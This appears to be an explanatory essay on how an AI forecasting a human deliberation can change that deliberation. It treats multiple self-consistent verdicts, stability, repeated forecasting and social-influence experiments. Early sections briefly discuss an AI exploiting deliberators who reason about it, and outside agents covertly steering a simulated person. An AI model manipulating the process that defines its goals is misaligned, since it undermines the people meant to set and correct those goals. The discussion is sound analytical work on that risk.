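# Choosing among several self-consistent verdicts when an AI predicts a deliberation that depends on its own forecast

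## How a forecast can change the deliberation it predicts

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The designers describe a process by which people could work out the AI's goal, usually long and careful reflection under good conditions, and have the AI pursue whatever that process would conclude, rather than writing the goal down themselves. For example, EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes aiming the AI at what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the idea. He worried that whoever writes values into a very powerful AI today would probably write in today's mistakes too, perhaps with no later chance to correct them.

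An AI built this way has to forecast how a deliberation would end. The people deliberating may learn or guess the forecast and change their minds because of it. Since the forecast can affect the outcome, several different forecasts may each come true if the AI makes them. Very little work directly addresses which one the AI should act on. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from economists, who encountered the same feedback in the 1950s while studying price forecasts and election polls.

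The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), made the idea precise enough to serve as a goal. His definition starts with the simplest model that fits a record of one particular person's inputs and outputs. It then places the modelled person in a favourable environment, with a computer to help, and takes whatever they settle on. The whole process is a program that, if run to the end, would output a number, the value that person would assign to the world after all that reflection. The AI's goal is to make this number high. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

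Nobody can run the program. It would take a very, very long time to finish, and the AI has to act in the meantime, so it has to estimate the answer. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the goal as a function of actions:

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′, given everything it knows about what the reflection would conclude. Christiano is not worried by the AI's uncertainty about that conclusion, because the AI can weigh the possibilities and act sensibly, much as a person does who must act before hearing back from their boss. He also thinks the imagined reflection need not be wiser than the AI, because a benefit that people would see only after a thousand years of thought cannot guide the AI unless it anticipates that they would see it.

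Suppose a city water company has an AI that runs its pumps, and the company must decide whether the AI may shut a contaminated main without first asking the duty engineer. The company tells the AI to do what a panel of twelve residents would decide after a year of study. Contamination has to be dealt with sooner than that, so nobody convenes the panel, and the AI estimates the probability p that the residents would say yes. Shutting the main without asking is worth 1 if the panel would have allowed it and −2 if the panel would have forbidden it, while asking first is worth 0. The expected value of acting without asking is therefore p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so the AI acts when p is above two thirds and asks when it is below.

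### How the forecast gets back in

The simplest way for the forecast to reach the residents is for somebody to tell them. A real panel might well ask for it. The AI has presumably read everything they have read and much more, so its estimate of where their reflection is heading looks like useful evidence about where the arguments lead. A simulated panel could get the forecast from its briefing papers, or from an AI model running on the computer that the designers have given it. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research takes this kind of influence for granted and sees no fault in it as such. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), he argues that people consult a predictor because they want its answer to inform and move them.

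The forecast can also reach the deliberators without anyone telling them, because they can work it out. They know, or may suspect, that an AI will act on their conclusion, so they can ask what such an AI would expect them to say.

Readers argued about this online soon after Christiano made his proposal. One commenter worried about what decision theorists call acausal control, which is influence over someone who receives no signal from you but reasons about what you would do. The hypothetical person in Christiano's definition might think through how the AI would respond to each possible answer, and the AI might exploit that to get an answer that is easy to maximise. The commenter thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the hypothetical person was supposed to output.

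The reply was that the AI has no control over a program that does not listen to it. It described Christiano's setup as a reversed AI box. An AI box is a sealed environment meant to keep an AI from influencing people outside, whereas here the people are sealed in and the AI is kept out. On this view, the process should produce its answer without any input. The AI rightly controls the quantity that the deliberators define, since its whole job is to raise that quantity, but for safety it must not control the deliberators while they are defining it.

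That distinction is clear in theory, but the deliberators may not want to keep it. Another comment in the same discussion suggested that they might find it useful to blur the distinction by simulating part of the AI, or by reasoning about what it would do under each definition they could give it. They have good reason to, because they steer the AI by thinking about how it will respond. A rule against modelling the AI would then be a precaution they could drop once they understood enough theory to model it safely.

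The no-input rule lets nothing into the room, so nobody can give the residents a forecast, but it does much less to stop them from guessing one. Guessing only requires a panel clever enough to think about its own situation, and idealised deliberators are clever by design. Their guess can't be exact, because an AI that simulated the panel in full would have to simulate the panel's model of the AI, which would contain another panel, and so on. Both sides must therefore approximate, and the panel's approximation will probably be cruder. Even a crude guess may be enough to influence the deliberation, since a resident who is fairly sure that the AI expects a yes can already react to that.

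Deliberators might simply decide not to react to a forecast. A version of this idea appears in the replies to *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong post that reported an objection to Christiano's approach that Christiano agreed was serious. The poster withheld the details, and the replies treated the objection as a blackmail problem. One reply held that everything depends on how the simulated research team thinks such issues through, and that the team can spot any trap an outsider can and refuse to bargain with anyone until it is ready. This is a reasonable policy against threats, but it is less convincing for forecasts, because a deliberator who gives weight to a good forecast is not obviously making a mistake. If a well-informed predictor expects you to conclude yes after a year of study, that is some evidence that the case for yes is good.

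Agents other than the AI may exploit the same vulnerability. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) considers an agent with far greater resources that simulates the specified person. Such an agent could predict what the person will say and, if it could also alter the person's surroundings, control the result without the person noticing.

Christiano later reworked his proposal, partly because hypothetical humans unlike any real ones might reach bad conclusions. In the newer version, the people whose judgement counts live in the real world, protected by their AI. Ideally none of them would ever have reason to think "I must be one of the people responsible for defining the AI's goal". He conceded that this might not work, since some of them may realize that something in their past went badly and keep quiet, because an honest report would lead the AI to choose another path on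 which they would never have existed.

People who know that an AI will act on their answer may answer differently for that reason alone. The AI can predict this changed answer like any other fact. A loop appears only when their answer depends on what the AI predicts. The two cases are similar and easy to confuse.

### Forecast, reaction function and verdict

The deliberators are the real or simulated people whose considered conclusion the AI is meant to act on, such as the twelve residents in the water company's case. The forecast, p, is the AI's predicted probability that their deliberation ends in "yes".

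The reaction function, g, gives the probability g(p) of a "yes" once the deliberators take the forecast p into account. It must be defined for every p between 0 and 1, including forecasts the AI would never make, because the AI has to compare them. Heitzig, whose function plays the same role, adds that the AI should treat its own report as an intervention. It should work out what would happen if the panel saw p, without treating the fact that it reported p as evidence about anything else.

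A self-consistent verdict is a forecast p that stays correct once the deliberators have taken it into account, so that g(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point of g, and "self-fulfilling forecast" means the same thing here.

The blind verdict, a, is the probability of "yes" when the deliberators have no forecast to react to. Heitzig calls the corresponding quantity a no-information baseline and interprets it as the reaction to an AI that declines to answer. But residents on a panel who watch the AI decline may behave differently from residents who never heard of a forecast, because they have at least learned that it declined.

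Suppose the residents on the water panel would say yes with probability 0.55 without seeing a forecast. They are wary, so the surer the AI is that they will let it act without asking, the more they suspect that something is wrong and the harder they look for reasons to refuse. Their reaction function is g(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the forecast probability of a yes and g(p) is the probability that they say yes after seeing that forecast.

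The AI correctly works out the blind verdict and announces 0.55. Once the residents read the forecast, the probability of a yes falls to 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47, so announcing the forecast makes it wrong. Announcing 0.47 also fails, because the residents find that reassuring and the probability rises to about 0.52. If the AI announces 0.5, the probability of a yes is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the forecast is correct. The panel therefore has a self-consistent verdict of 0.5, which differs from the blind verdict of 0.55.

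### Does a self-consistent verdict always exist?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public prediction of social events was impossible, and in 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies prompted more writing on forecasts that alter what they predict. Two papers in 1954 showed how such forecasts could still be correct. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, treated the problem in general, using the market for an ordinary commodity as its model. Herbert Simon's paper treated election polls that sway voters.

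In the commodity market, suppliers decide how much to produce according to the price they expect, and a public forecast P changes what they expect. The resulting price is therefore a function of the forecast, p = R(P), and a correct public forecast is a number P* such that R(P*) = P*. Palacio-Vera (2023) recounts in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a number exists whenever R is continuous and its variables are bounded. Grunberg later wrote in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

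When the forecast is a single probability p, proving that a self-consistent verdict exists does not require Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. On a graph of g(p) against p, the self-consistent verdicts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal g(p) = p. Since g(0) and g(1) are probabilities, g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If g is continuous, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere.

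For the wary water panel the crossing looks like this:

| Forecast p | Reaction g(p) | g(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The argument that a self-consistent forecast exists depends on the residents' response changing continuously with the forecast, which may not be true. If the AI may forecast only "yes" or "no" and the residents always do the opposite, neither forecast comes true. Letting the AI announce a probability p of agreement does not help if the residents follow a sharp rule, such as agreeing for certain when p is below 0.5 and refusing for certain otherwise. The actual probability of agreement then jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 without ever equaling p, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

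One objection to Simon's 1954 proof was that it used continuous variables, although votes come in whole numbers. Whole-number votes don't prevent the proof from applying to an AI's forecast of a panel, because g is a probability, and a panel of twelve can have any probability of saying yes. A problem does arise if the AI can predict the deliberation with certainty. A simulated deliberation with no randomness always gives the same answer to the same input, so for an AI that understood it perfectly, g(p) would be either 0 or 1 for every p. Unless g is constant, it must then jump somewhere, so the crossing argument no longer guarantees a self-consistent verdict, though the panel may still have one. The guarantee returns to the extent that the AI is unsure how the deliberators would react and its uncertainty shifts gradually as p does.

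Suppose the residents with the sharp rule have to infer the forecast, and their error is equally likely to be anywhere within one percentage point in either direction. They may then mistake a forecast just under a half for one just over it, so g no longer jumps from 1 to 0 but falls steeply, from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. It crosses the diagonal at 0.5, so a self-consistent verdict now exists. That verdict is not much use, because if the AI misses it by half a percentage point and forecasts 0.495, the residents agree with probability 0.75.

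A correct forecast can exist and still be very hard to find. To find P*, the forecaster needs to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera observes that forecasters may never learn what P* is even when it exists. He cites a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which suppliers plan each season's output from earlier prices. In that model, a perfect public forecast lets the price settle, given some stability conditions, but an imperfect one keeps it from ever reaching equilibrium. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

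The practical lesson about R is that the water company's AI must know what the residents would conclude after hearing each possible forecast, such as 0.2 or 0.7. For most of these forecasts, it will never have an example of a panel that heard them to learn from.

How a panel reacts to the forecast also affects how many self-consistent verdicts there are. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route to avoid traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that correct public predictions are possible mainly in groups with a good share of hermits, where the equilibrium does not depend on expectations and small disturbances die away. In a group made up entirely of trackers, a public prediction that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private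 prediction was available. His model assumes very many actors, each with a negligible effect, so it fits twelve residents only loosely, but the distinction still applies. The wary panel reacts to the AI's forecast as hermits would. Its curve always falls while the diagonal always rises, so they meet exactly once. A deferential panel, which treats a confident AI as a good guide to its own better judgement, behaves like trackers. Its curve rises, as the diagonal does, so the two may meet more than once.

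Heitzig is troubled by that possibility. He is concerned that there may be several self-consistent answers, and much less concerned about whether one exists. He says that the equation g(p) = p usually has several solutions, which is too strong as a general claim, since a panel that never hears the forecast has only one. But his example is plausible. A founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the AI announces 0.1, money and effort dry up until 0.1 is right. If it announces 0.9, enough people invest to make 0.9 right. An announcement of 0.8 would also be self-consistent, but unstable. If the water company's residents were like those investors, the same AI could truthfully report 0.1 and ask the engineer, or truthfully report 0.9 and shut the main.

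## When a deliberation has more than one self-consistent verdict

Suppose now that the residents on the water panel are deferential instead of wary, so a confident forecast draws them towards it. Their reaction function is

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(0.9 − p)

and their blind verdict is a = 0.55, as the wary panel's was.

The self-consistent verdicts are the values of p for which g(p) = p. The p on each side cancels, which leaves (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(0.9 − p) = 0, so the only solutions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

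| Forecast p | Reaction g(p) | g(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | +0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.264 | −0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.484 | −0.016 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.765 | +0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.964 | −0.036 |

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a curve with the same three solutions. In its example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The paper's curve deviates from the diagonal 1.5 times as much as the residents' curve does.

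The residents' own curve stays within 5.4 percentage points of the diagonal, with the largest gap at a forecast of 0. The AI's choice of forecast still affects what it does. Shutting the main without asking is worth 3p − 2, which is −1.7 at a forecast of 0.1, −0.2 at 0.6 and +0.7 at 0.9. The AI therefore shuts the main if it forecasts 0.9 and asks the duty engineer if it forecasts 0.1 or 0.6. The residents, the contamination and the arguments for and against are the same in all three cases, and each forecast gives the correct probability.

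### Slopes, stability and basins

The three verdicts differ in what happens when the AI gets the forecast slightly wrong. Suppose it aims at a self-consistent verdict p* but announces p* + e, where e is small. The probability of a yes is then approximately p* + g′(p*)e, where g′(p*) is the slope of the curve at p*, or how many points the probability of a yes rises for each point the forecast rises. If the AI then announces this new probability instead, the remaining error is approximately g′(p*)e, and after n such corrections it is roughly g′(p*)ⁿe. The error shrinks toward zero if the slope is less than 1 in absolute value and grows if it is greater than 1.

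For the deferential panel the slope is g′(p) = −3p² + 3.2p + 0.31. Its values at the three verdicts are:

| Verdict | Slope | Reaction to a forecast 0.01 too high | Error after one correction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1061 | 0.0061 | stable |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.6115 | 0.0115 | unstable |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.9075 | 0.0075 | stable |

A forecast of 0.6 is correct, but the AI would have to announce exactly that number. If it announces 0.61, the residents' willingness rises slightly above 0.61, and each correction raises the forecast further.

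The slope can also be negative. For the wary panel it is −0.6 everywhere, so each correction lands on the other side of 0.5 but closer to it, and the verdict is stable. The panel that agreed when the forecast was below 0.5 and refused when it was above had a slope of −50 once some error in reading the forecast had smoothed its reaction. Its only self-consistent verdict is extremely unstable. Even when there is only one such verdict, an AI may not find it by correcting its own mistakes.

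The basin of a stable verdict is the set of starting forecasts that repeated correction takes to that verdict. On the deferential panel, forecasts below 0.6 lead to 0.1 and those above 0.6 lead to 0.9. The curve always rises, so a forecast below 0.6 produces a reaction below g(0.6) = 0.6, and repeated correction can never cross 0.6. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the reaction is lower than the forecast, so each correction moves down towards 0.1. Below 0.1 the reaction is higher, so each correction moves up towards 0.1. The same argument applies above 0.6. The blind verdict, 0.55, lies just inside the lower basin.

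The boundary can be far from the middle. In Heitzig's startup example, which has self-consistent answers at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the slopes are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. The boundary is at 0.8, so the founder's investors have to hear a forecast above 0.8 for the optimistic answer of 0.9 to sustain itself.

### What produces one verdict or several

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a predictor that reports self-consistent forecasts could try to use it only where there is exactly one such forecast and it is desirable. This requires someone to know when there is only one.

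A panel can't have more than one self-consistent verdict if the probability of a yes, plotted against the forecast, has a slope below 1 in size everywhere. If 0.1 and 0.9 were both self-consistent, for instance, raising the forecast from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the probability of a yes by the same amount. The average slope between them would then be exactly 1, which the condition rules out. Oesterheld and colleagues state the condition for forecasts over any number of outcomes, using a theorem of Banach's about functions that bring points closer together.

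A similar condition appears in machine learning, for models whose predictions change the population they describe. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) measure how strongly the population responds by a number ε, and prove that there is a single self-consistent model if ε is less than γ/β, where γ and β describe the shape of the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. For squared error γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which for a single forecast probability is the slope condition again. They call a self-consistent model "performatively stable", a term that would cover the verdict at 0.6 as well as the other two.

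A slope above 1 is necessary for several verdicts, but not sufficient. On the deferential panel, the slope exceeds 1 for forecasts between 0.3 and about 0.77, peaking at about 1.16. If a news story made these residents 1.5 percentage points less likely to agree at every forecast, the slope would not change, but the curve would fall below the diagonal for all forecasts above about 0.07. The verdicts at 0.6 and 0.9 would disappear, leaving only the one near 0.07. An AI whose estimate of the curve is off by a percentage point or two could therefore be wrong about how many self-consistent verdicts there are.

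Several verdicts thus require people whose willingness, over some range, rises by more than one point for each one-point rise in the forecast. This can happen even among sensible adults, because a group vote can amplify much weaker individual reactions. Suppose eleven of the twelve residents vote, with the twelfth in the chair, and each independently votes yes with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. Each resident's probability of voting yes then stays between 0.25 and 0.75, whatever the forecast. Near an even split, though, each extra point of individual willingness adds about 2.7 points to the chance of a majority, so at p = 0.5 a one-point rise in the forecast raises that chance by about 1.35 points. The panel has an unstable verdict at 0.5 and stable ones near 0.06 and 0.94.

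The amplification depends on the residents voting independently. If discussion brought them all to the same opinion before the vote, the panel would behave like one resident, with a slope of 0.5 and a single verdict. But discussion may also make each resident more sensitive to what the others think, which would tend to raise the slope.

One of the weaker reasons for a resident to lean towards the forecast is that it seems to be evidence about the merits. The AI could have truthfully announced 0.1 or 0.9 to the same deferential panel about the same arguments, so a resident learns very little about the merits from hearing 0.9. If all the residents discount the forecast for this reason, the curve flattens, and if it becomes flat enough, only one self-consistent verdict remains. A panel that ignored the forecast completely would return to its blind verdict of 0.55.

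Residents who want to agree with one another still have a reason to follow the forecast, even if they know it is arbitrary. Similarly, a driver has good reason to keep right where everybody else does, even knowing that keeping left would have worked too. Someone who values a united panel can use a forecast of 0.9 to coordinate because all the others have heard it. So understanding the loop removes it for people who treated the forecast as evidence, but probably not for people who wanted to coordinate.

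Self-interest can produce the same pattern. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) analyse a game in which each player starts with an endowment and can give up a share c of it to help the group. If the number of contributors falls below a threshold, everyone loses the whole endowment with probability r, which is larger than c. A player therefore gains by contributing only if that contribution brings the group exactly to the threshold. A forecaster publishes a prediction of whether each player will contribute, and the players trust it fully.

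Suppose the AI predicts that nobody will cooperate. Góis and colleagues point out that in their game this prediction is always self-fulfilling when every group needs more than one cooperator to succeed. No player can then rescue a group alone, so they all keep their money. When all the players belong to a single group, the AI can also make a self-fulfilling prediction by naming exactly as many cooperators as the group needs. The named players cooperate because the group would fail without any one of them, and the others keep their money because it will succeed anyway.

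With three players and a threshold of two, four of the eight possible predictions would come true if made: nobody cooperates, or one of the three possible pairs does. If each player starts with 1, cooperating costs 0.3 and the risk is 0.5, the players end with an average total of 1.5 if nobody cooperates and 2.4 if a pair does. A forecaster that optimizes only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either outcome.

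The number of self-fulfilling predictions also depends on who affects whom. Góis and colleagues place three players in a line. Each player's group is that player and the immediate neighbours, and a group succeeds if at least two thirds of its members pay. The players at the ends will pay only if the middle player does. But if both of them pay, the middle player's group succeeds anyway, so the middle player keeps the money. The only self-fulfilling prediction is therefore that nobody pays.

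The game assumes complete trust and perfectly calculating players, and a citizens' panel doesn't fit either assumption very well. But residents can face a similar choice without any money at stake. Arguing for an unpopular answer takes effort and can lose them friends, so they may not bother if they think the answer is bound to lose. A forecast of no would then discourage some residents from arguing for yes.

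### When the verdict is a text or a ranking

Most questions people would want an idealised deliberation to settle don't have yes-or-no answers. The water company might ask its panel to write the rule for shutting mains, or to rank five possible responses to contamination. The AI can still forecast by giving a probability for each possible answer. A self-consistent verdict is then a set of probabilities that the panel reproduces after hearing them.

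The number of self-consistent verdicts can grow very quickly. Suppose a panel picks one of n options, and the chance of each option is proportional to the square of its forecast probability, so that popular options gain and unpopular ones lose. Any forecast that gives equal probability to one or more options and none to the rest is then self-consistent. There are 3 such forecasts for two options, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten, though only the n forecasts that give one option all the probability are stable. The number can also grow quickly when the forecast covers what each person will do. If the group in the game above had twelve members and needed seven cooperators, there would be 792 self-fulfilling predictions, one for each way to choose the seven.

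Having more than two options also changes the geometry. When the forecast is a single number and the curve rises, the AI approaches a stable verdict steadily from one side, and one unstable point marks the edge of that verdict's basin. With three or more options, the edge is a line or a surface. Heitzig works out cases with three outcomes in which repeated forecasts spiral into the self-consistent answer or zigzag across it, depending on how the audience reacts.

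If the AI announces a single text, a self-consistent verdict may not exist, because the continuity argument needs probabilities that can shift gradually. For example, a panel that always finds one thing to amend in any draft would never endorse the draft it receives. Forecasting a probability for each possible text restores the guarantee in theory, at least if the list of texts is finite and the panel's reaction changes gradually with the forecast. In practice, twelve residents would have to form a view on a probability distribution over thousands of documents, which would be a strange thing to ask of them.

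Stability also becomes harder to define, since it is unclear what counts as a small error in a text. Suppose the residents would settle on a rule allowing the AI to shut a main after two failed chlorine readings. If the AI announces a draft that requires three readings and the residents change it back to two, the two-reading rule looks stable against that error. But moving the word "only" may be a smaller change in letters and a much larger change in what the rule permits. Whoever chooses how to measure the distance between texts therefore partly decides which texts count as stable.

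Heitzig's framework can avoid some of these problems because it lets the predictor report chosen statistics of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. The water company's AI could forecast only the probability that the residents' rule would allow it to shut this main today. The answer is then a number again, so the slope test applies. The drawback is that two rules that agree about today's main may disagree about everything else.

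### Do real groups behave like this?

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people saw what others in their group had chosen so far. A running tally creates a loop similar to the one a forecast creates, although it doesn't predict the final result. Each person's choice responds to the tally and then changes it for the next person. If groups that start alike and see the same options reach different outcomes, that suggests more than one outcome can sustain itself.

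Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, offered 14,341 participants a set of unknown songs to download. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable, and some songs were hits in one world and among the least popular in another. The best songs rarely did badly, however, so the feedback from download counts did not fully determine which songs succeeded.

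In a later version, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity of the songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded appeared at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and the inverted ranking did not sustain itself for the market as a whole. Many songs therefore seem to have had more than one self-sustaining level of popularity, while the best had only one. People in the misled market also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that some of them noticed that the recommendations were poor.

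Falsely positive signals can have a larger net effect than falsely negative ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 website comments, some of which were randomly given an artificial first vote. Comments given an up-vote went on to attract more up-votes than untouched ones. Comments given a down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel the effect. If panels behave the same way, an over-optimistic forecast would be more likely to sustain itself than an over-pessimistic one.

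How far these results carry over to a deliberation depends partly on how the influence works. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the music data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A forecast might likewise affect which arguments residents examine without changing what they think of those arguments. A panel with a year to work would presumably examine the arguments on both sides, so its reaction curve should be flatter than that of someone browsing music for a few minutes.

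The music worlds also might not have stayed apart. In a reanalysis, van de Rijt found that the worlds with social influence were drifting towards the worlds without it. This drift would be expected if there were only one self-consistent outcome and the groups were approaching it slowly.

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) found no such drift when they applied the same design to political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They recruited 4,581 people in the United States for two experiments, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and chose statements on which few people already had a view. In the first experiment, 2,271 people were divided among ten separate worlds and gave their own opinions on 20 statements. In eight of the worlds, the colour of the text showed which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree.

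In the two worlds without this information, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement differed by about 0.1 on average. With it, the gap was 0.29 among people who identified strongly with their party and 0.21 among the others. Which party took which side was close to arbitrary. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in some worlds and less favourable in others. When Macy and colleagues compared the eight worlds in pairs, the parties had swapped sides 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

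The first ten people to answer had a large influence. Their partisan split on a statement correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who answered later. The split in the worlds without influence was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.18 in one place in the paper and apparently 0.43 in another.

Macy and colleagues showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, because exact figures let small deviations accumulate until a trend reverses. This probably helped to keep the worlds apart, and the same principle applies to forecasts. Suppose a panel's chance of a yes is 0.5 without a forecast, 0.55 after hearing "probably yes" and 0.45 after hearing "probably no". Either forecast would be self-consistent. If the AI instead gave the panel exact probabilities, and each one-point rise in the forecast raised the chance of a yes by only a tenth of a point, the only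 self-consistent forecast would be 0.5. A vague forecast can therefore have two self-consistent answers even when the audience barely reacts to it.

Their second experiment bears more directly on reasoned deliberation. Another 2,310 people saw the same statements, but before giving an opinion, each person picked the most plausible explanation for their party's position and then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a $100 prize for accuracy. Macy and colleagues had expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but influence weakened, and 38% of the predictions went against the signal from earlier participants. The split in the worlds with influence now correlated at 0.69 with the split in the worlds without it, but at only 0.42 with the first ten people's answers. Macy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the extra tasks drew people's attention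 to the content of the statements.

If choosing an explanation from a list of three can do that much, a year of study might leave little room for the loop. On the other hand, the participants never spoke to one another, and Macy and colleagues expect that influence would have been much stronger in a chat room, where people feel pressure to conform. Members of a real panel both study at length and talk to one another, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The experiments' subject matter also favoured the loop, since the researchers deliberately picked songs that nobody knew and statements on which opinions were weak. People who already hold firm views about their water supply may be harder to influence.

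A simulated panel could differ again, especially if its members are language models and not detailed copies of people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of language-model agents repeatedly choose names in pairs, with a reward for choosing the same one. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. They could also develop a strong collective preference for particular names even when the agents showed none individually, and a small committed minority could switch the rest to a different name. The game rewarded agreement and had no right answer, so it was almost bound to have several stable outcomes. A question about water safety does have a right answer, but the members of a simulated panel might still favor agreeing with one another, and an AI that had tested them only one at a time could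 miss how strongly the group would lean toward one verdict.

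## Settling on a verdict by repeated forecasting

If the water company's AI can't solve g(p) = p directly, it can look for a solution by trial. It makes a forecast, finds the probability of a yes given how the residents react, uses that probability as its next forecast, and repeats. Each round computes pₜ₊₁ = g(pₜ), where pₜ is the forecast after t rounds. If the forecasts stop changing, the AI has found a self-consistent verdict.

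This loop can also arise without anyone designing it. Companies often retrain their predictive models on recent data, and if the old model's predictions influenced those data, each retraining is one round. Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure repeated risk minimisation and write it as

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

where θ is the model's parameters and D(θ) is the data that appear once model θ is in use. When the model is a single probability and the loss is squared error, the best fit is the average outcome, so the formula becomes pₜ₊₁ = g(pₜ).

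If ε < γ/β, there is only one self-consistent model, and the procedure converges to it from any starting point. Here ε measures how strongly people react to the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ, so after t rounds the distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times its starting value. For a panel and squared error, εβ/γ is the steepest slope of g.

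The wary panel meets the condition because its slope is −0.6. Its forecasts converge to 0.5 from any starting point. If the first forecast is 0.55, the forecast after ten rounds is about 0.0003 from 0.5.

### The deferential panel

The deferential panel's slope exceeds 1 for some forecasts, so the theorem does not apply. Repeated forecasting still converges, but the verdict it reaches depends on whether the first forecast is above or below 0.6.

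| Round | Starting from 0.55 | Starting from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.496 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.383 | 0.759 |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The blind verdict of 0.55 is a natural place to start, since it is what the AI would forecast if it ignored its own influence. From there, the procedure ends at a 90% chance of no, even though the residents lean slightly towards yes without a forecast. If the AI had overestimated the blind verdict by six points and started at 0.61, the procedure would have ended at a 90% chance of yes.

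The verdict can also depend on the number of rounds. If the company wants to know which answer is more likely, an AI that starts at 0.55 reports yes after four rounds and no after five. Starting from 0.65, the forecast passes the two-thirds mark on the third round, so an AI limited to two rounds asks the engineer, and an AI limited to three shuts the main.

The AI could instead keep revising its forecast until it settles. This takes infinitely many rounds in theory, so in practice people stop when the corrections fall below some threshold, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. But corrections are small near an unstable verdict as well as near a stable one, so the AI can stop too early. Suppose the threshold is one percentage point. The first correction is 0.8 points from a forecast of 0.55 and 0.7 points from a forecast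 of 0.65, so the AI stops immediately, at 0.54 or 0.66. With a threshold of half a point, the forecasts continue to 0.106 and 0.885.

### Real and simulated rounds

If each round needed a real panel that deliberated for a year, twenty rounds would take twenty years. Kehrenberg and colleagues think repeated risk minimisation is only viable when a simulation can easily supply samples of people's reactions, not when the samples have to be collected from real deployments, which is harder. So the AI would probably run the loop inside its own model of the residents and announce only the last forecast. The residents then couldn't tell where the loop started or how many rounds it ran.

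The result is only as reliable as the simulation, and there is little data to check the simulation against. As far as Kehrenberg and colleagues know, nobody has built a dataset by deploying one model after another in the real world and recording the reactions. Most experiments combine a real but static dataset with an invented rule for how people respond.

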